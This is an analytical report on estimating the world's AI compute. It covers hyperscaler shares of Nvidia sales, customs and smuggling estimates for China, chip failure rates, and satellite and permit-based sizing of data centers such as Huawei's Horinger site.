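Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft supplied 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta 9.3%, Amazon 7.5% and Google 5.6%. Nvidia's data center business brought in about 88% of total revenue in 2024, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was about 21%. The research firm Omdia instead estimated chip counts for 2024, with 485,000 for Microsoft, 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon, 169,000 for Google and 125,000 for Oracle.

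The discount factor corrects for the lower prices that the largest customers pay. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, then:

**discount factor = (1 − *hd*) ÷ (1 − *d*)**

If buyers who make up half the market get a discount of 5 to 10%, as SemiAnalysis reports, each dollar they spend buys 3 to 6% more chips than the average price implies. Epoch AI's model puts 2024 sales of H100s, H200s and B200s at about 2.87 million. With a 21% share of spending and a factor of 1.04 for the discount, Microsoft would have bought about 630,000 of them, 1.3 times Omdia's count. That count may have covered only part of the year, since Omdia's total for all customers was also well below Epoch AI's.

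Companies' purchase announcements are not much more reliable. In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper GPUs that year, about 50% more than Omdia later counted, and it never confirmed whether it did. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas. Systems with that many chips should have cost about $20 billion, so the $40 billion probably included a larger expansion or other equipment.

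Capital spending is most useful for estimating the chip purchases of Microsoft and Meta, which depend mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which is implausible during an AI building boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13% and left Microsoft's at 21%. But when it estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capital spending, it got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The evidence is consistent with either set of figures.

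Google and Amazon are harder to check because both also spend heavily on their own chips, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses too. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. It mostly rules out 5% or less and considers 15% unlikely.

Oracle's share can be checked against the size of Abilene, its largest project. A share of 7 to 8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025, and Abilene held about 250,000 H100e by September. It is plausible for a company's largest site to hold half of its purchases, but this check is too rough to distinguish a share of 7% from one of 10%.

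CoreWeave is the best documented large owner. It reported 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and has since published its power capacity every quarter. Epoch AI estimates from these figures that CoreWeave had the equivalent of 781,000 H100s running at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000. The interval is probably too narrow, because Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. Epoch AI's cross-check using the ratio of compute to power at Abilene gives 734,000, which is below the interval.

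Custom chips are easier to assign to owners. Until the end of 2025, Google owned practically all TPUs, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e. In 2026, Anthropic began buying TPUs as well as renting them. It has ordered $21 billion worth, and Epoch AI expects it to take 10 to 20% of the year's output.

The five hyperscalers owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. The estimate is weakest for the category "Other", which includes roughly a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips. This category consists mostly of dozens of smaller cloud companies, along with projects backed by governments outside the US and companies that run their own clusters. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Smuggled chips also seem to come mostly from this group, since the known cases involve server makers and smaller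 Asian cloud companies. Anyone who adds smuggled chips to China's total has to subtract them from "Other" to avoid counting them twice.

### What customs records can show

Chips aren't always in the country where their owner is headquartered, and lists of known data centers cover only a minority of the world's AI compute. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) treats Epoch AI's list of Chinese clusters as a lower bound and also tracks trade in AI-related goods. Epoch AI has since launched its AI Chip Imports explorer (October 27, 2026), which estimates AI compute by country from customs records and data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

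To apply the basic balance to a country, an estimator needs to know how many chips it imports and exports. Customs offices, however, record goods by category and value, and seldom by chip model. Nearly all countries use the Harmonized System, which assigns each type of product a six-digit code. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia classifies its servers under 8471.50 and its accelerators under 8473.30. The first code also covers ordinary servers, and the second covers computer parts of every kind. Separating AI servers from other servers is harder than separating them from laptops, which have their own six-digit code. Tom's Hardware also says the codes can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops, but that is true only of the broad heading 8471.

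An estimator has to decide how much of the trade is AI hardware, then divide its value by an assumed price per H100e. A large, sudden rise in a category suggests AI hardware, since few other goods could cause one. But when Taiwan's exports of computer equipment to Malaysia surged in the spring of 2025, an analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware could not tell whether buyers were rushing to beat a US deadline or Malaysian factories were processing the goods for other markets.

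Records for the chips alone are even less useful. World imports under 8542.31, the code for processors, came to $304 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Hong Kong was the largest importer because traders there re-export most of the goods. OEC attributes the United States' much lower rank to domestic chip production and to design companies that manufacture in Asia. For AI chips, a more important reason is that they usually enter the country inside servers, which are recorded under another code.

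Many of those servers come from a third country. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers and are expanding in Mexico and the United States. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, reports that China's share of US computer imports fell from 51% in 2020 to 4% in 2025, while imports from Mexico rose from $26.4 billion to $89.9 billion.

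Suppose Mexico imports accelerators worth $30 billion from Taiwan, builds them into servers and exports the servers to the United States for $40 billion. Adding up every country's imports counts each accelerator twice. Subtracting the dollar value of Mexico's exports from that of its imports gives Mexico minus $10 billion of AI hardware, because the price of the servers also includes other parts and the assembler's margin. The subtraction works only after converting both flows into numbers of chips. If the assembler moves to Texas, the same accelerators enter the United States as computer parts, and an estimate that counts only server imports misses them.

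World Trade Atlas notes that BACI, a widely used set of harmonized trade data, lists Taiwan under "Other Asia", so the main source of AI servers doesn't appear under its own name. Trade data also misses chips that a country both makes and uses, because they never cross a border. For China, Huawei's output has to be added using factory and analyst estimates, which are uncertain.

The US share of 72% is based on where chips are located, so it doesn't confirm that the five hyperscalers own 71%. The hyperscalers keep some of their chips abroad, and CoreWeave, xAI and others also have chips in the United States.

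The ownership and customs estimates of China's share differ by a factor of about 2, mostly because the ownership estimate of 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips from Chinese makers other than Huawei. Smuggled chips would add about 3 percentage points at Epoch AI's median, and the other Chinese chips would add about 1 point on ChinaTalk's figures, bringing the total to between 9 and 10%. The match with the customs estimate is only approximate, because that estimate includes part of 2026, when the world's stock was much larger.

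### When two countries' records disagree

Both countries in a trade keep records, and comparing them can reveal goods that one side didn't report. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI calls this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A Chinese importer has less reason than the exporter to hide the chips, since selling chips restricted by US export controls is not illegal in China.

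Lawful trade can produce such a gap too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, and exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells them to China, the Chinese records will list Malaysia and the Malaysian records will list Singapore. Some of the servers may also contain no AI chips. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the price per H100e in the largest US prosecution so far.

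### Estimating how many chips were smuggled

Documents that name individual chips cover very little of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research nonprofit in Washington, searched Chinese procurement records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade records for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million. These records prove that restricted chips reach China, but in a single case US prosecutors have alleged a diversion worth almost 200 times as much as those 50 shipments. Estimates of the total therefore depend on statistical models.

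The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and ChinaTalk reports the 90% interval as 17,500 to 780,000. The evidence came from press investigations. CNAS (2025) cites a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, arrests in Singapore over servers worth $390 million, and a Chinese founder's guess that the country had more than 100,000 H100s.

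The model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses these inputs, gives 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, or 118,000 chips a year. If both quantities follow lognormal distributions, the 90% range of the product has an uncertainty factor of about 40. Knowing the exact number of sellers would reduce it only to about 30, because nearly all the uncertainty is in how many chips each one sells.

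Much of the width of this range arises because CNAS draws one average volume and applies it to all 75 sellers, so in some runs every seller sells very little and in others every seller sells a great deal. Drawing each seller's volume separately would make the large and small volumes offset each other, and the range would be far too narrow. Epoch AI compromises by letting volumes differ between sellers while having all sellers share good and bad years.

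| Estimate | Year | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 46 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 6.5 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 | 6.8 |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figures in the table to H100e, assuming that about a third of the chips were older A100s. The medians for 2025 are closer when counted in chips, at 216,000 and 280,000, than in H100e. Epoch AI thinks that about half of that year's smuggled chips were Blackwells, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumed.

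ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, although the number of chips that had reached China had not changed. It had increased the lower bound in its model after US prosecutors accused several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI converts that hardware to about 141,000 H100e, more than half of ChinaTalk's earlier median. Another case of that size could change the estimate again, so an uncertainty factor of 3.2 seems too small.

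Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways. The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains, about 282,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 90% of these come from two cases, the Supermicro prosecution and that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections of its sites found about 86,000. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China, so the model assumes that anywhere from none to all of them did. The Supermicro indictment states explicitly that $510 million worth of hardware reached China, and the model assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in the case did.

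The midpoints of both ranges leave about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI multiplies this by 80% because some reports may be false or exaggerated, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. A detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000, close to the model's median of 530,000. A rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives 190,000, which nearly reproduces the model's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate therefore accounts for most of the uncertainty, and there is no direct evidence for its value. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

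The resale estimate uses the model of sellers and volumes, and adds chips that buyers obtained without going through a gray-market seller. Its median is 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It could be too high if sellers buy from one another, because a chip sold twice would be counted twice. CNAS notes that most of the sellers reporters interviewed work with several distributors.

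Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates to get its overall median of 660,000. Averaging lowers the uncertainty factor to 5.5, from about 9 for diversion and 10 for resale, because a draw that is too high from one estimate is often averaged with one that is too low from the other. This reduction is justified if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. But some cases appear in both data sets, and both rely heavily on the same journalists, so the true factor is probably between 5.5 and 10.

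### Failure, retirement and resale

All these methods count chips that somebody once bought. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that failures had removed 7% of the Nvidia computing capacity sold so far, or up to 27% on pessimistic assumptions. Fast growth keeps this share down, as it does for retirements. If a constant fraction of working chips fails each year and cumulative sales grow exponentially:

**share lost = *f* ÷ (*f* + *g*)**

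Here *f* is the failure rate and *g* the growth rate, both continuously compounded. The world's stock grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so *g* is 0.96. At that growth rate, a failure rate of 7% a year removes about 7% of everything ever sold. If growth slowed to 30% a year, the same failure rate would eventually remove 21%. Ignoring failures will therefore cause a much larger error once sales level off than it does now.

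At today's growth, a loss of 27% would require about 30% of chips to fail every year. CoreWeave's accounts are weak evidence against that. Epoch AI assumes that none of the GPUs CoreWeave added in 2023 and 2024 have left service, and calculates that the fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. If 30% of the older chips had failed during the year without replacement, the estimate would fall to about $4.4 billion. But higher rental prices or heavier use could have offset such a loss, and CoreWeave may have replaced failed chips.

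Owners also retire chips that still work. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave retired half of its 2022 fleet, a mix of older and weaker cards, within a year. It expects no retirements in 2026 because demand for older chips remains strong. A shortage of power hasn't led owners to replace older chips because, at Epoch AI's assumed rental prices, newer ones would do more computing with the same power but earn hardly any more rent. An H100 rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.47 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, so it earns $1.36 per kilowatt-hour. A B200 at $3 an hour earns $1.44, and a B300 earns $1.33.

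Losses are probably higher in China. The A100s, A800s and H800s that it bought legally, about 217,000 H100e, were all at least two years old by the end of 2025. At a failure rate of 7% a year, about 13% of them would have failed. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. ChinaTalk's total doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

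Resale does not change the world total, but it makes ownership estimates out of date because Epoch AI assigns each chip to its first owner. Epoch also assumes that none of the chips Nvidia attributes to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI were later resold into China. The known cases support this assumption for new chips, but they are weak evidence about what will happen to the millions of Hopper chips that these companies will eventually replace.

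### How uncertain ownership and location are

The range for Meta comes from the two ways of using its capital spending. The range for chips inside China runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends of ChinaTalk's intervals for lawful imports, smuggling and domestic production. The Malaysian range is the gap between the two countries' records.

| Quantity | Range | Uncertainty factor |
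|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's running chips, end of 2025 | 734,000–805,000 H100e | 1.1 |
| Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, 2025 | 11–14% | 1.3 |
| Google's TPUs, end of 2025 | 3.1–4.5 million H100e | 1.5 |
| Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips, 2025 | 30–60% | 2.0 |
| Chips inside China | 1.1–3.0 million H100e | 2.6 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | 5.5 |
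| Servers shipped from Malaysia to China, 2024–2025 | $0.6–3.8 billion | 6.3 |

Estimates of how many Nvidia chips a large, known owner has are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5. This factor combines uncertainty about the owner's share with uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales. An error in total sales affects every owner's estimate in the same way, so a comparison between two owners can be more reliable than either estimate alone. Their uncertainty intervals may therefore overlap even when there is little doubt which owner has more Nvidia chips.

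For location, the factor depends mainly on the size of a country's share. If the customs estimate has wrongly placed up to 5% of the world's compute in the United States instead of China, or the reverse, the US share could be anywhere from 67 to 77%, a factor of 1.15, and China's from 5 to 15%, a factor of 3.

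## Finding and sizing AI data centers

Customs records can show that AI servers entered a country, but not which building received them or whether they are switched on. To find out, researchers look for the data centers themselves. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers hub, a public database, uses satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each large site's power and compute.

### From chips to a working cluster

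Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over links within and between server racks. A company that spends too little on this network gets less training done with the same chips, even though its H100e count is unchanged.

Even a complete count of the chips at one site does not show whether they work as one cluster. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share an owner or operator, whether or not they are networked. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an earlier survey by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, tried to count only chips linked on a single campus, but found that public reports almost never describe the network. It counted poorly connected systems anyway, because an owner can upgrade the network for about 10 to 20% of the system's cost. Some developers have also trained models across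 several campuses. A site's total is therefore best read as the compute its owner could link with modest extra spending.

The delay between a chip's sale and its first use also affects estimates for single sites. When Epoch AI guesses which chips are in a new building, it assumes that the owner installed them one quarter after buying them. For a Google data center that opened in early 2026, for example, it assumes a mix of sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* makes a similar allowance when it estimates OpenAI's compute. Getting the building ready can cause a longer delay. At Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the first two buildings began operating about six and eight months after their roofs were finished.

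A finished building may also be only partly in use. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* relays an August 2026 Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had completed a one-gigawatt site filled with Chinese chips and switched on part of it. At the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, a gigawatt of servers would hold about 480,000 H100e. That is more than half of ChinaTalk's count of all the accelerators Chinese companies have supplied, so assuming that the whole site was running could badly overstate China's compute.

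### Finding a site

Epoch AI usually learns of sites from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases and social media posts, and then looks for them in satellite images. A New York Times report led it to Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Analysts scanned images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. A search for one site can also turn up others, as when the team found new Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park. If the images don't reveal a site, a permit often gives its address.

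From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. Three features together distinguish it:

- **Cooling equipment.** Rows of boxes with fans on top stand around the building or on its roof.
- **Backup generators.** These are usually diesel engines in long, thin containers, lined up beside the building. They have exhaust stacks but no fans.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open gray lot with transformers and cables. In China it is often inside a building, with only the cables visible.

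A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The study adds that a substation next to a data center may serve other customers, and that the power plant may be too far away to appear in the same image. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's hub, so the two sources are not fully independent.

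### Images, permits and company statements

Once analysts have found a site, they combine several kinds of evidence, each with its own weakness.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free Sentinel-2 images, 10 meters per pixel | When land clearing, buildings and roofs appear | Too coarse to count cooling units |
| Commercial images, 30 centimeters per pixel or finer | Type and number of cooling units, fans on each unit | Often hundreds or thousands of dollars per image |
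| Air-quality permits | Number and capacity of generators and gas turbines | Plans change, and many local governments publish nothing online |
| Company statements | Chip counts, power capacity, opening dates | Announced dates may be too early |
| Drone video and thermal images | Whether equipment is running, and its exact type | Someone has to fly a drone near the site |

US data centers normally need air-quality permits because their diesel generators pollute. A permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and their combined capacity often matches the site's peak load. But the largest AI data centers increasingly install much less backup power than they use, so estimates based on their generators can be too low.

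Images are a useful check on what companies announce. The Federation of American Scientists tracked a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 showed that parts of the foundation were still missing, and the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

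Independent forecasts can also be too early. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that Meta Prometheus would reach one gigawatt of total facility power in May 2026. Prometheus is not among the five largest sites on Epoch AI's current list, and the fifth has only 473 megawatts of IT power, so Prometheus has probably missed that date by a wide margin. The hub also forecast that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data center in Memphis, would reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, but the current estimate is 1.1 million. Estimators should therefore separate planned capacity from capacity already running.

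Images can also show whether a company has complied with its permits. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at the first Colossus site, also in Memphis, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. A satellite image from October 2025 showed 12.

### From fans to megawatts

Almost all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the server produces it. The cooling system's capacity therefore limits how much power the servers can draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted separate statistical models for different types of equipment. The models predict a unit's capacity from features visible in an image, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area.

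The estimate then takes two steps:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**total facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove. It is between 1 and the peak PUE. Peak PUE is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power capacity, whereas ordinary PUE compares average energy use over a period. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for all other operators unless it has better evidence. When it knows how many chips a site has, it calculates IT power from that number instead, and trusts that result more.

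One of Google's buildings in Omaha shows how the first part of the calculation works. Images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates that each tower can remove about 30 megawatts of heat, for a total of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry's standard conversion equates three gallons per minute with one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts. The permit therefore implies a capacity of 211.7 megawatts, within 1% of the model's estimate.

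The model estimates this building's cooling capacity well, but an estimate of IT power based on that capacity would be too high by a factor of more than 2, even with a correct fan count. With an overhead between 1 and 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling could support 175 to 210 megawatts of IT equipment, while Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives each building only 79 megawatts. Spare towers, kept for hot days or repairs, could be one reason.

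### How accurate the sizing is

The same cooling unit can remove very different amounts of heat depending on how the operator runs it, and an image doesn't show the fan speed. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly exact. In other cases where it had a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

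That range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was originally bigger, and Epoch AI then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. Some of the reference values are also estimates. Based on a separate analysis, Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. This figure is a better guide for a site the team has not studied before.

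Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause a much larger error. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook the cooling units on one building for evaporative cooling towers, and the model's estimate was 1.5 gigawatts. That is more than the IT power of the largest entire site now in the hub, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts. The team recognized that the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The mistake would have been harder to notice if the estimate had been more plausible.

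The cooling model does not currently cover some buildings because they have no visible cooling equipment to measure. Amazon's standard data center, for example, has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

Combining several sources can narrow the range. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports of the site's power and others from the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI chose 147 megawatts, which it considered the most trustworthy estimate and the most consistent with the others. If the highest estimate were correct, the true figure would be 29% higher than that.

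The estimates for the first Colossus site agree less well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Epoch AI's calculations range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity is 300 megawatts. Colossus uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to apply a different model to each.

### How much compute the hub covers

Missing sites affect an estimate of the world's total AI compute more than errors in sizing known ones. Epoch AI estimates that its hub covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. If the true share is 46%, the world total is 2.2 times the hub's total. Across the interval, it ranges from 1.3 to 3.3 times the hub's total.

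Epoch AI calculates the hub's coverage by comparing the hub's total with its own estimate of chip sales. Multiplying the hub's total by 2.2 therefore reproduces the sales estimate and cannot confirm it. The data centers alone give only a minimum for the world total.

Coverage has improved quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* compiled data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, mostly using company announcements, an international ranking of supercomputers and reports of training runs. It estimated that these systems made up 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. When the hub opened in November 2025, its 13 US sites alone, which were among the largest and had been identified from the air, held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then. That was about 17%, a similar share from far fewer sites. The hub now has 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of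 IT power, or 19.6 gigawatts including cooling and other loads.

The earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, also shows how uneven public information can be. It found about 830,000 H100s and H200s, or 18 to 33% of the estimated 2.5 to 4.5 million made by the end of 2024 (the paper's own figure is 20 to 37%). It found less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of the H20s that Nvidia sold to China. By company, it located 43% of Meta's reported H100s but only 5% of Google's and none of Amazon's or Apple's. The paper suggests that Nvidia and AMD publicize successful projects to attract customers, while companies that make chips for their own use have little reason to do so. A ranking of owners based on the survey would therefore partly reflect how openly they announced their systems.

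The hub prioritizes the largest sites, includes smaller ones abroad to be less centered on the United States, and mostly excludes data centers that began operating before 2024. Little of today's compute was installed before then, but owners can put new chips into old buildings, and the hub would omit many of those chips.

Epoch AI thinks sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. As a rough estimate, if the hub's 15.1 gigawatts are 46% of the total, and the missing sites have the same amount of compute per megawatt, another 17.7 gigawatts are missing. That would be about 350 sites at 50 megawatts each. Using the ends of the coverage interval gives a range of 80 to 700 sites.

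### Huawei's data center in Horinger

On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI published a report by Ben Cottier on a Huawei data center in the Horinger district of Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier estimates that the site has 7% as much compute as Colossus 2. It has 18% as much IT power (170 megawatts, compared with 946), but its Ascend chips do less computing per watt.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists the evidence for each building:

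| Building | Started operating | IT power (megawatts) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By June 2025 | 42 | Finished structure, moving fans |
| 4 | By May 2026 | 45 | Finished structure, moving fans, parked cars |
| 5 | By August 2026 | 83 | Finished structure, moving fans |
| 2 | December 2026 (forecast) | 46 | Official completion filing in September, plus three months to install servers |
| 6 | February 2028 (forecast) | 135 | Building times at Horinger and another Huawei site |

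Spinning fans show up as colored smears because many satellites record each color a fraction of a second apart. In March 2026 the team also saw water vapor above Building 1's cooling towers and took it as a sign that the towers were still working. Building 4 had no vapor and still had a crane over it, so the team did not count it as fully operational. Its main structure had been complete for a year by then, so an estimate based on finished buildings would have counted it more than a year too early.

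The Federation of American Scientists warns that parked vehicles show only that staff are probably present. Moving fans show that the cooling system is on, but not how many servers are running. Epoch AI's dates also depend on when a satellite took a usable picture. Epoch AI had only seven high-resolution images of the site, so a building could have opened weeks before the first image that showed it working.

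Cooling also helped distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. Huawei cleared land for three zones at the same time, but the northern zone never got the dense cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI leaves it out.

For Horinger, Epoch AI adds a step to the standard cooling formula, multiplying the buildings' capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article in the Spanish technology magazine Xataka, gives the combined capacity of Buildings 1, 2, 4 and 5 as 286 megawatts. That appears to be the figure before the adjustment, since 76% of it is 217 megawatts, almost exactly the sum of the four buildings in the table. The district-wide rate may not apply to Huawei's AI buildings. If every rack in the three operating buildings were in use, their IT power would be about 224 megawatts instead of 170.

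The substation's capacity supports the lower estimate of 216 megawatts of IT equipment, provided that the substation is the site's only large source of power. Xataka reports that it can supply 304 megawatts. With a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, 216 megawatts of IT equipment would need 260 to 302 megawatts in total, just within that limit. With every rack full, the site would need at least 343 megawatts, more than the substation can supply. The backup generators, which Xataka reports can supply 230 megawatts, could not carry the whole load in either case.

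The chips are harder to verify than the power, and no image can show which Ascend model is inside the data center. According to Xataka, Epoch AI estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. Those sales figures come from analysts, who disagree about dies, yields and product mix.

### Other difficulties in China

Air permits give analysts a second source for many US sites. For Horinger, Epoch AI had company disclosures and a local government announcement. It has less evidence for a site in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, run by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 221 megawatts of IT power and 123,000 H100e, making it larger than Horinger. It lists ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner of the chips. The owner matters because Epoch AI often infers the type of chip from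 it, and here it assumes Ascend 910Cs. If the tenant had installed Nvidia H20s instead, the building would contain far less compute as measured in H100e.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that Chinese announcements often leave out the type and number of chips, and sometimes give a performance figure without specifying 8-, 16- or 32-bit arithmetic. Some give one total for several campuses, or count racks instead of chips. In 2022, China also stopped submitting systems to the Top500, the international ranking of supercomputers, after US sanctions had followed several earlier announcements.

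Even so, the survey covered China about as well as it covered the United States. In each year from 2020 to 2024, the Chinese systems it found had 10 to 20% of the 16-bit computing capacity that the market research firm IDC estimated for the country. But it found almost none of the Nvidia chips made for China, because many Chinese entries gave a total speed without naming the hardware.

### Whether anyone would notice an undeclared site

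Published work suggests that the largest AI data centers are fairly easy to find, but small ones are hard to find. Epoch AI argues that large data centers are hard to hide because they need cooling equipment to keep billions of dollars' worth of chips from overheating. Construction also exposes them, since free satellite images repeatedly show land clearing and new roofs while a site is being built. Among the sites in the hub at its launch, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years.

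The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious. Its study concludes that satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding unknown data centers, because even very large ones may look too generic. It also describes automated searches as mostly conceptual so far. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who co-wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use.

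Epoch AI's experience fits both positions. It recognized Amazon's buildings in Mississippi easily, but only after a newspaper had narrowed the search to one county. Searching a whole country without such a lead is a much larger task, and an owner who wanted to keep a site secret would also try to prevent leads. The hub's success in finding sites that companies announce, or at least don't conceal, is weak evidence of how often it would find a hidden one. A blind test could measure this by having analysts search a region containing data centers whose locations only the testers knew.

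A searcher in China would also have many candidates to sort through. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 633 hyperscale and large data centers in 2023. Most large data centers at that time did ordinary computing, so a searcher who found one would still have to determine whether it was used for AI. Dense cooling can identify the AI sites, as it did at Horinger, unless the operator uses a design that hides the cooling equipment indoors.

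Smaller data centers are harder to recognize in satellite images because they can occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, where a few cooling units on the roof would look normal. The Federation of American Scientists restricts its study to sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to detect sites with more than 10,000 H100s, but such sites could need as little as 17 to 20 megawatts, including cooling. The public evidence does not support this expectation, though it may still be right because intelligence agencies have better satellites and other sources.

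Splitting a large cluster into small sites would slow the links between its parts, but the compute missing from the hub's count would not reveal the sites. Even at the top of the 90% interval for its coverage, the hub misses 21% of the world's AI compute, which would have been more than 6 million H100e in mid-2026. Most of that probably belongs to owners who are hiding nothing. A secret network of 200,000 H100e would be about 3% of this remainder, too little to stand out. Detecting it would take informants, inspections or records of individual chips.

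### Uncertainty for one site and for all sites

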